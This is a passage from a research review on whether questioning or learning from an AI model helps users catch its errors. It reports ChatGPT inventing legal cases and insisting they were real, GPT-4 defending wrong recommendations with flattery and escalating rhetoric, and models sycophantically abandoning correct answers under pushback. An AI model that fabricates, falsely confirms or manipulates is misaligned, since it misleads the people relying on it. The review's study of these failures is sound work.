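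Task difficulty can push the comparison the other way, because people have more reason to ask questions about hard tasks and the model is more likely to get them wrong. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 5% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and people question it on 10% of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the assistant would be wrong on about 22% of the tasks where people questioned it and 12% of the rest. Even if questioning removed a third of the errors, the questioned work would still have a higher error rate (14%), so questioning would look harmful when it had actually helped.

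Finally, people often question an answer because they have already noticed something wrong with it. If someone sees an April invoice filed under March and asks the assistant why, they caught the error before asking. A count of conversations would still associate questioning with caught errors, just as Perry and colleagues' survey associated distrust with secure code.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems without running an experiment on style. They can give everyone the same tasks, as Fernandes and colleagues did, so that no one gets an easier set, although a question can still be harder for one person than for another. They can also test people's knowledge beforehand to help account for differences in expertise. Neither method removes the third problem, because it arises within a single person working on a single task.

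### An experiment that would settle it

The solution is to assign the style at random, with separate groups for the different behaviours, something like these:

| Group | What participants do after receiving the assistant's output |
|---|---|
| Instruct | Accept it, or ask only for changes in format or style |
| Question | Ask for the reasons behind at least two claims, or dispute them |
| Learn | Ask the assistant to explain the ideas needed to judge the output |
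| Check | Compare at least two claims with an outside source, without further chat |
| Reread | Read the output again for as long as the questioners spend talking |
| Free choice | Use the assistant however they like |

Every participant would start from the same set of written outputs. A minority would contain planted errors, which should include omissions as well as false statements. The rest would be entirely correct so that researchers could also measure false alarms.

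The benefit of questioning the assistant also depends on how it responds. If it admits a mistake whenever users ask about it, they will learn of the mistake, but if it always defends the mistake, they may become more convinced of it. Researchers could measure how much this matters by having the assistant admit the mistake in a random half of the conversations and defend it in the rest.

The rereading group controls for time. Questioners spend longer on each output, and they might notice a missing termination fee just by looking at the page for another three minutes. If rereaders catch as many errors as questioners, the conversation has added nothing beyond the extra time.

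Comparing the free-choice group with the assigned groups would measure the selection problem directly. Suppose questioners in the free-choice group catch 16 percentage points more of the errors than delegators do, but people assigned to question catch only 2 points more than people assigned to instruct. Most of the 16-point difference would then reflect who chooses to question, or when they choose to. The weak version of the hypothesis would be true, but the strong version would be nearly false.

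Participants should take a knowledge test beforehand, and each group should contain a similar mix of experts and novices. The analysis should keep people in their assigned group even if they don't follow its instructions. Dropping people from the directive group because they looked something up anyway would remove its most careful members and bring back the selection problem.

Such an experiment would need to be much larger than Perry and colleagues' study, but still manageable. If each person saw one planted error, researchers would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. If each person saw four, about 155 per group might be enough, assuming that someone who catches one error is only slightly more likely to catch another (a correlation of 0.2). Six groups of that size would total about 930 people. Marcoccia and colleagues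 recruited more than three times as many for their film questions, although several hundred accountants or programmers would be much harder to find.

The questioning group would also have to show a higher d′, not just a higher catch rate. People who question an assistant because a researcher told them to may ask more perfunctory questions than people who are curious. A null result would therefore be strong evidence against telling users to question their assistant, but weaker evidence that voluntary questioning is useless.

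## Does asking the assistant to explain or defend an answer expose its mistakes?

Questioning an assistant exposes some mistakes, but the reply comes from the same model that made them. The model may generate a convincing defense of a wrong answer, or retract a right one as soon as the user objects.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had waited too long to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, so he used ChatGPT for help with the federal law. He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, then asked for supporting cases, then for more. ChatGPT made up several of the cases, and Schwartz cited them in a filing in March 2023. A colleague signed the filing without looking up any of them.

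Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases.

The judge, Castel (2023), wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT to confirm its answers. In May, Schwartz implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. In June, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that ChatGPT answered without regard for the truth, and that its reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel concluded that the changing story undermined Schwartz's credibility, and fined him, his colleague and their firm $5,000.

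On either account, the reply was useless as a check, because ChatGPT would presumably have said the same about a real case. Independent checks worked much better. Schwartz, Avianca's lawyers and the court all looked for Varghese and couldn't find it, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that it was not authentic.

But a check only helps people who are prepared to believe the result. Schwartz testified that when his search failed, he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent one.

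### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation gives the user something to examine, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Si and colleagues later found that people who used ChatGPT's explanations to judge factual claims relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong.

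In a newer experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 420 students faced an assistant that argued against an answer they had got right with an average confidence of 95%. A one-line hint naming the wrong answer persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation persuaded 42%. The hint lacked the conversation's reasons, flattery and back-and-forth, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

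People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In another of the experiments, students discussed the question they felt least confident about, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right all four times. Yet students did rate the unreliable assistant as wrong more often, giving it 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the reliable one.

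According to GPT-5.5's labels for the 3,563 conversations from all four experiments, participants asked probing questions in about half and openly disagreed with the assistant in 31%. Longer conversations offered little protection against persuasion. Each extra message was associated with slightly less persuasion in one experiment, and the researchers found no relationship in two others.

People who are used to questioning other people may expect someone defending a false answer to slip up. In the last experiment, human advisers were less persuasive when they argued for false answers, persuading 33% of participants, compared with 65% for true ones. GPT-5 persuaded 63% for false answers and 78% for true ones. The gap looks larger for the human advisers, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

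Friendliness may help persuade people. The language model was more likely to succeed when its first message flattered the participant, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State article, describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar deliberately varied a chatbot's manner. They told 477 people that they were testing a health assistant. The chatbot gave each person false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Since each person sent only one prompt, the experiment shows the effect of a chatty style, not of a long discussion.

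Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button for checking the claim. Nearly half clicked the button when they had the choice, and trust fell only among those who clicked. Those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, though in one version everyone had to click to continue. Because the chatbot gave everybody false information, the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell true claims from false ones or just made them more suspicious of the chatbot.

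### When the model defends its error

Unlike the students' assistant, which was instructed to argue for a set answer, GPT-4 defended its mistakes without such instructions when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned it. Randazzo and colleagues, who identified the three styles of work described in the previous section, closely examined 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the full study had 244 participants, so the 72 were probably the minority who challenged the model.

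The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the tactics in GPT-4's replies. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Walsh describes how the replies escalated. When consultants first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics. When they pushed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept the recommendation. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language.

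The apologies may be the most misleading part of GPT-4's replies. A consultant who reads "You are correct in your assessment" could easily think that the new answer accounted for the objection, when the conclusion hadn't changed.

An assistant should defend a correct answer, so doing so is a fault only when the answer is wrong. The consultants appear to have been working on the business case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed so that GPT-4 would tend to fail. Walsh does not report how often the consultants gave in. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond quite differently to a challenge.

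### When the model gives up a right answer

Many models have the opposite problem, sycophancy, which means they tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which asking only "are you sure?" led models to change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

Some changed answers could be corrections, so a high rate of change isn't bad in itself. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of change. A model may abandon a correct answer even though the user has offered no new information, or it may correct a wrong answer once the user supplies evidence. The paper warns that suppressing the first kind can also weaken the second.

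Pushback did far more harm than good in two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, according to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). When the models were right, pushback led them to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time. When they were wrong, it led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14% of the time. The Qwen model was more vulnerable to "Are you sure?" than to appeals to authority or emotion, while the Llama model was most vulnerable to emotional appeals.

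Suppose a model like these answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the user challenges every answer. At rates of 42% and 13%, the model loses about 34 right answers and gains about three, which leaves at most 49 right. If each question had only two possible answers, about 36 answers would change, and 34 of those would have been right originally. A user who took a changed answer as a sign that the original was wrong would nearly always be mistaken.

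More capable models still have this problem, but to very different degrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models with about 760,000 short replays. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model had committed to and one scripted line from the user, and the researchers compared it with a version without that line. The models' ranking by how easily they gave way when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely expressed doubt.

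The effect was several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided, but questions on which the models were certain still made up about half of the total in the most affected cases. On questions with a correct answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. A changed answer probably deserves more weight when it comes with new working that the user can follow.

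How much a concession reveals also depends on how readily the model concedes. In the experiments with students, the language models gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations where it was false and in one of 1,467 where it was true. A concession was almost certain evidence of an error because the models had instructions to maintain their position. A concession from a sycophantic assistant would reveal very little. A refusal to concede wasn't reassuring either, since the models also refused in the other 92% of conversations where their position was false.

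### Longer conversations can add errors

A conversation can lower the quality of a model's answers even when the user doesn't challenge them. In 2025, Laban and colleagues reported that language models performed 39% worse on average, across six kinds of task, when users revealed their requirements gradually instead of all at once. According to a summary in *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), they attributed the drop to models answering too early and then relying too heavily on their own earlier, possibly mistaken replies.

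Newer models still do worse in such conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) spread test questions with known answers over several turns. The simulated user could add or change details, or switch from a related task to the real one. Every conversation ended with the original question fully specified, so the correct answer stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right. The first four columns after the task column cover conversations with at most two such changes, and the last covers conversations with six.

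| Task | One complete request | Details added | Details changed | Task switched | All three kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Searching for information | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Fixing software | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

The researchers used 200 maths problems, 100 tasks each for queries and search, and 50 for software, so differences of a few points could be chance. But GPT-5.5's fall in maths from 99.0% to 80.5% is far too large to be chance. It made two mistakes with complete requests and 39 after six changes. A user would have to catch 37 of those 39 mistakes, or 95%, to end up with as few as someone who made complete requests and checked nothing. Other models' maths scores fell by similar amounts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which fell from 98% to 82%.

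None of these simulated users asked for an explanation or doubted an answer. People add and change details when they iterate, and in maths those changes alone lowered GPT-5.5's score by only two or three points. Switching tasks lowered scores much more. The results are therefore a warning about long conversations that move between tasks, but they don't show that asking "why?" once makes the next answer worse.

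Models seem to lose track of what the user currently wants. GPT-5.1 identified the current request 98% of the time after the user added two details, but only 82% of the time after the user switched tasks twice. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) similarly attributes the problem to misunderstood requests, not a lack of ability. Restating the request only partly helps. When Tack and colleagues repeated everything the user had asked for at each turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after a switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with one complete request.

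A later benchmark, *ToolTurns* (November 2026), found a similar decline, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of that decline may come from the scoring, because the AI judge didn't see the tool results from earlier parts of the conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that giving models documents to consult improved answers overall, but that models still did worse when requests came gradually rather than all at once, whichever retrieval method was tested.

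The gap may not last. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to respond to a gradually revealed request as they would to a complete one. The models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

### When questioning helps

Explanations do help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones in some conditions, as they did for the confident students in the experiments above. In discussions without feedback, the assistant persuaded these students 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it didn't, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, a d′ of roughly zero.

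People who were less sure of their answers got little of this benefit. Pooling the four experiments, the researchers estimated that a language model arguing for the truth had a 17-percentage-point advantage with people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but only a one-point advantage with people who were 50% confident. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, and questioning helped least when people were unsure.

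Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were also somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested questioning more directly. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered three of the four questions correctly.

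The researchers taught all participants to cross-examine the model by asking for specific facts first, presenting each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat between questions, and requesting detailed reasoning. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers.

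Participants did catch some errors, ending up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. The researchers read these conversations and found 40 in which participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

That is a success rate of 37.5% on the questions the model got wrong. If participants' first answers to these questions were about as good as their first answers overall, they were right on more than half of them before the conversation. Cross-examination may therefore have led them to abandon more right answers than it helped them find on the questions where they most needed to be sceptical.

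Looking for contradictions probably also works less well with stronger models. GPT-3.5 often gave different answers when people asked about the same thing in different ways. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra, when wrong, was nearly always wrong again on repeated tries, which leaves fewer contradictions to find.

Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but overall accuracy didn't clearly improve (73% compared with 69%), and the probabilities they assigned to their final answers were less accurate. They moved less towards the model's answer in general, with no clear sign that this depended on whether the model was right. Reading both sides may mainly have made people more cautious.

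In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Online research is a form of independent verification, but people can still search for support and stop when they find some. Schwartz's search failed, but he too interpreted the result in the model's favour.

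### Which questions are worth asking

A follow-up question is informative if the reply is likely to depend on whether the original answer was right. "Are you sure?" is usually uninformative because some models will confirm the answer and sycophantic ones may retract it, whether or not it was right. Other questions are more informative, mostly because the replies give the user something to examine.

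| Question | How it could expose an error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | The model happens to correct itself | It may abandon a right answer |
| "Is that source real?" | The model happens to admit inventing it | It may invent the confirmation too |
| "How did you get that?" | A step conflicts with something the user knows | A newcomer may just find it persuasive |
| "What is the best case for the other answer?" | The other case turns out stronger | It may also cast doubt on right answers |
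| The same question in a new chat | The two answers disagree | Strong models often repeat their mistakes |
| "Where exactly can I check this?" | The source is missing or doesn't support the claim | The user has to open it |

Phrasing also matters, because a user who asks "Isn't it 4 March?" reveals what they believe, and a sycophantic model may simply agree. Asking "How does this library read 03/04/2026?" avoids revealing a preferred answer and invites an explanation that the user can test with one line of code. In a long conversation, it makes sense to ask the complete question in a new chat, so that the model can't rely on its earlier replies.

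Asking for a source is useful even when the model invents one, if the request is specific enough. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* gave a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, a series of published US court decisions. Castel notes that the case printed there is *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court decided. The docket number belonged to another case, *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Anyone who looked up either number would have found the wrong case, regardless of what ChatGPT said about *Varghese*.

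## Does learning-oriented use build the knowledge needed to spot errors?

People who ask an assistant for explanations and then do the work themselves tend to learn more than people who have it do the work. But they don't clearly learn more than people who work without AI, and researchers do not seem to have tested whether they later catch more of an assistant's mistakes.

There is a good argument that learning-oriented users should be better at catching errors. Recognising a mistake requires some knowledge of the subject, and people gain much of that knowledge through practice, which includes getting things wrong and finding out why. Directive users skip this practice because the assistant does the work for them, so over time they learn less and miss errors they would otherwise have recognised. For example, an accountant who has always had an assistant work out depreciation may not recognise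 a wrong figure.

This argument concerns d, the chance that a check exposes an error, in the formula for uncaught errors, S = e(1 − vd). Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and two people each check half of its outputs. One has practised and spots 67% of the errors in the outputs they check, while the other hasn't and spots 50%. The first misses errors in about 6.7% of all outputs and the second in 7.5%. The gap is small because both leave half of the outputs unchecked, so knowledge makes the most difference for people who check a lot.

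Most of the research tests whether using AI reduces what people learn. It is largely an assumption that people who know less will miss more of an assistant's errors.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The best-known experiment is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had no AI. Both groups could search the web and had 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed each second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones.

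All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The questions covered concepts, predicting what code would do, and finding faults in code.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second program and nobody with AI did.

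The gap between people with and without AI was widest on the quiz questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while they worked (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them alone. Some of these errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding ideas in Trio that the quiz also tested, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a function.

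Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Time | How they used the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min | Had it write all the code |
| Progressive AI reliance | 4 | 35% | 22 min | Began with a question or two, then had it write the code |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | 24% | 31 min | Had it fix or check their code, over 5 to 15 queries |
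| Hybrid code-explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min | Asked for code together with an explanation |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | 65% | 22 min | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves |
| Generation-then-comprehension | 2 | 86% | 24 min | Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three, who used the assistant to understand Trio, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI.

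The four people in the "iterative AI debugging" group best illustrate the difference between iteration and learning. They sent many queries and took the longest, so they would look highly engaged in a chat log, but they scored lowest on the quiz. Among all participants with AI, the number of queries had no clear relationship with quiz scores, but those who devoted a larger share of their queries to debugging tended to score lower (r = −0.41). People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in.

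The 86% is striking because those participants began the same way the delegators did, by having the assistant write the code, but there were only two of them. In groups of two to seven people, one unusual participant can shift the average a lot. Participants also chose their own pattern, so the people who asked about concepts may already have been better at this kind of programming. Anthropic draws no causal conclusion from the patterns.

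No one planted errors in the assistant's code, so the quiz is only a proxy for catching AI mistakes. The fault-finding questions come close to testing this directly because they show participants faulty code, but participants presumably knew it contained a fault. Someone who can find a bug when asked to may still paste in code with the same bug without checking it.

### Criticisms of the Trio experiment

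A critical review on a software engineering blog, *Opinionated Read*, points out that the quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people could recall within minutes. The scores might have been different a day or a week later. The objection is fair, but a delay wouldn't necessarily favour the AI users. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory new research suggests*, describes an experiment in which people who studied new material with ChatGPT's help tended to remember less of it weeks later.

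The experiment included only four people with under four years of coding experience, far too few to test the review's further claim that the least experienced programmers worked much faster with AI and learned no less. More than half of the participants had at least seven years. They were experienced programmers learning one new tool, so the results may not apply to people learning to program.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less per task when they delegate but argues that they may make up for it by doing more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task as other people, as in Goedecke's example, they would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to break even. The quiz scores happen to fit this example, since 50 is about 75% of 67, but the AI users in the experiment were less than 10% faster overall. Goedecke argues that the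 people who retyped the assistant's code lowered this figure, and calculates that the other AI users were 25% faster. That would bring them close to breaking even if each extra task taught them something new.

Goedecke also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already old. A better model would probably have caused users fewer problems, but it might also have given them fewer errors to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with coding agents, which leave people even less to do.

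### Does easy access to answers reduce learning?

Larger experiments with simpler tasks found the same thing. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran one with nearly a thousand high-school students practising maths, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the students were in Turkey and the researchers divided them into three groups. One had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

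GPT Base raised students' practice grades by 48%, but when they then took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam grades.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, isolated the effect of answers on demand more precisely. The researchers trained more than 200 chess club members for 12 weeks. All the students received automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity, and learned afterwards whether they had found the best move. The researchers randomly gave some of them a button that revealed the best move at any time.

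*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge) reports that students with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while students without the button improved by 64%. The gap came from requests for help with positions that were hard but within the student's reach. Asking about trivial or hopelessly difficult positions had little effect. Part of the gap may also reflect less practice, since students with the button played 24% fewer training games.

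These students went from asking for about five moves per game to asking for 11. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that they knew this was bad for them, and that the gap between the groups remained weeks after training ended. Stronger players also asked for too many moves, while more motivated players were harmed less. People who intend to delegate only occasionally may therefore end up delegating more, and being good at the task doesn't seem to prevent this.

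Even short sessions with an AI assistant can affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The second and better controlled of their two fraction experiments had 585 participants after exclusions. In that experiment, people who had used AI for about ten minutes solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone.

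A six-point drop is small, and it may exaggerate the harm, since some of the control group could have secretly used AI on the last three problems. Liu and colleagues asked them not to, but in the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

### Do hints and explanations prevent the loss?

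GPT Tutor is the best evidence that learning-oriented tools can help students learn, because the researchers chose which students used it. But it differed from GPT Base in both its hints and the teachers' input, so the hints may not explain the whole effect. Students who used GPT Tutor also did no better in the exam than students without AI, although they thought they had done significantly better, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

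In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people chose how to use the assistant and reported their choice afterwards. The researchers had tested everyone on three easy problems beforehand, and the groups' scores on these did not differ significantly.

| How people said they used the AI | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
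| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | not given |
| Control group (no AI available) | – | 77% | 7% |

These results suggest that asking for answers did the damage and asking for hints was harmless, but the groups may have differed from the start. The people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the problems, 12 points more than the control group. Neither group used AI, so it can't have caused that difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined in some way that three easy problems didn't reveal, and the same could be true of people who asked only for hints.

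In Liu and colleagues' study, participants lost nothing by guessing, so skipping a problem suggests they didn't want to try. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem may also give up on checking an assistant's arithmetic, although the study didn't test this.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, randomly varied how much help people could get. Their 132 participants solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could ask an assistant to reveal the position of one object, and others could ask for three. Participants lost a fraction of a point for each request.

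Once the help was gone, people who had received three positions performed about as well as those who had worked alone, while those who had received one seem to have performed somewhat worse (p = 0.08). Less help therefore may not always mean more learning. Wu and colleagues suggest that a weak hint interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Neither kind of help included an explanation, so the result applies more to partial answers than to explanations.

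Results also varied with how often people asked the AI. The 24 heaviest users later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people who had started at the same level and used no AI. The heaviest users also took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Light users did at least as well as similar people without AI. Matching people on their starting level makes this comparison fairer than most, but heavy users may also have been less interested in the puzzles, which could explain some of the difference.

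Explanations written by AI can teach people. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an older experiment with 274 people, in which maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The benefit looks larger than in experiments where the control group had textbooks or saw the right answer after each mistake, possibly because this control group had no help at all.

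It may also matter when people ask for an explanation. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. AI feedback on games that had gone badly improved players' later play, while feedback on games that had gone well made it worse. Players were far more likely to seek feedback after a success.

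### Spotting fakes after a month with a chatbot

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people detect false information. Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items on their own.

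The chatbot made people about 21 percentage points more accurate on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged right afterwards without help, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of that drop came from fake items. The estimates imply that accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the month while accuracy on real items barely changed, so people got worse at telling fake news from real news.

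This study had no comparison group doing the same task for a month without AI, so boredom could explain some of the decline. With such a group, it would be the strongest evidence that relying on an assistant lowers the catch rate. The chatbot's effect may also wear off quickly. When people judged items at the start of a session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy had fallen by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

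Rani and colleagues also had an AI model label what the chatbot did in the conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that conversations in which the chatbot gave the answer away were associated with worse independent performance. It calls these conversations "more directive", referring to the chatbot's replies rather than the users' requests. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (r = 0.29).

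These correlations are weak evidence. The chatbot asked guiding questions in about 40 of 48 cases, so the comparison depends on the eight or so in which it didn't. The researchers also tested around 20 strategies, so one correlation that strong would probably appear by chance. Cause and effect may also be reversed. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue with people whose first answer was wrong, so people who were bad at spotting fakes would have received more corrections regardless of how much they were learning.

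A medical study also found a drop in detection. In colonoscopies performed without AI, endoscopists found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced an AI aid and 22.4% of the time afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites this result in a review of earlier research. The doctors were looking for growths rather than AI errors, but they would need the same skill to notice a growth that the AI had missed.

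### Practice over months and years

People in real courses and careers have more than an hour to notice that they aren't learning. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, in *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, followed 68 university students through a course on reading and criticising research papers. Students could use AI for weekly homework if they reported it, and 23 reported using it. The three exams, taken without AI, asked students to summarise a paper and discuss its weaknesses, which is closer to looking for errors than solving fractions is.

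Students who had used AI scored 71% on the first exam, compared with 80% for those who hadn't. By the third exam, the scores were 80% and 82%. Among the AI users, seven mostly asked for help with their own drafts and ideas, while 14 mostly had the AI produce summaries, ideas or answers. Those seven scored about 10 points higher than the other 14 on the first exam, but that gap also closed later.

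Park and colleagues suggest that many students adjusted their use of AI once they saw how they performed without it, but not all did. One student who used AI only to summarise the papers scored 65%, then 48%, then 38%. The groups are too small to support much more than the idea that regular tests can show people what they haven't learned.

Yao's own research covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody recorded who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick attempts to fix bugs. In the general pool of users, people who showed more of these signs improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release. For each standard deviation increase in the signs, they gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

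The pattern disappeared among people who had reached the finals of elite competitions that ban AI. Among those who took up competitive programming after AI coding tools arrived, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with slightly better team results in one of these competitions. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI in place of their own practice, leaving those who use it to practise better.

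This is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, and Yao can't fully separate the two. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some of the ratings may reflect AI use. At most, the data suggest that the same visible habits can go with slower or faster learning, depending on whether the person is still doing the thinking.

### Do learners absorb the assistant's mistakes?

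Learning-oriented use can also teach users something false, a risk that delegating doesn't carry. People usually ask for explanations of things they don't understand, which makes it hard for them to tell when an explanation is wrong. A programmer who pastes in a faulty date function has one bug, but one who believes a false explanation of how the library reads dates may repeat the bug whenever they use the library, and may wrongly correct colleagues who understand it.

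This may be a particular problem for children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on primary-school maths, argues that young learners are less likely to question a chatbot because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. The argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it.

Most of the learning experiments can't test it either, because the assistants in them were almost always right.

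| Experiment | Result without AI | Did the assistant make mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 50% after using AI, 67% without | Could write correct code for both tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | 71% after using AI, 77% without | Had the correct solutions |
| Wu and colleagues | 4.15 of 6 for heavy users, 4.99 for matched non-users | Never |
| Rani and colleagues | Accuracy fell 15.3 points in a month | Researchers removed the items it got wrong |
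| *AI-Enabled Chess Training* | 30% gain with the button, 64% without | Revealed the best move |
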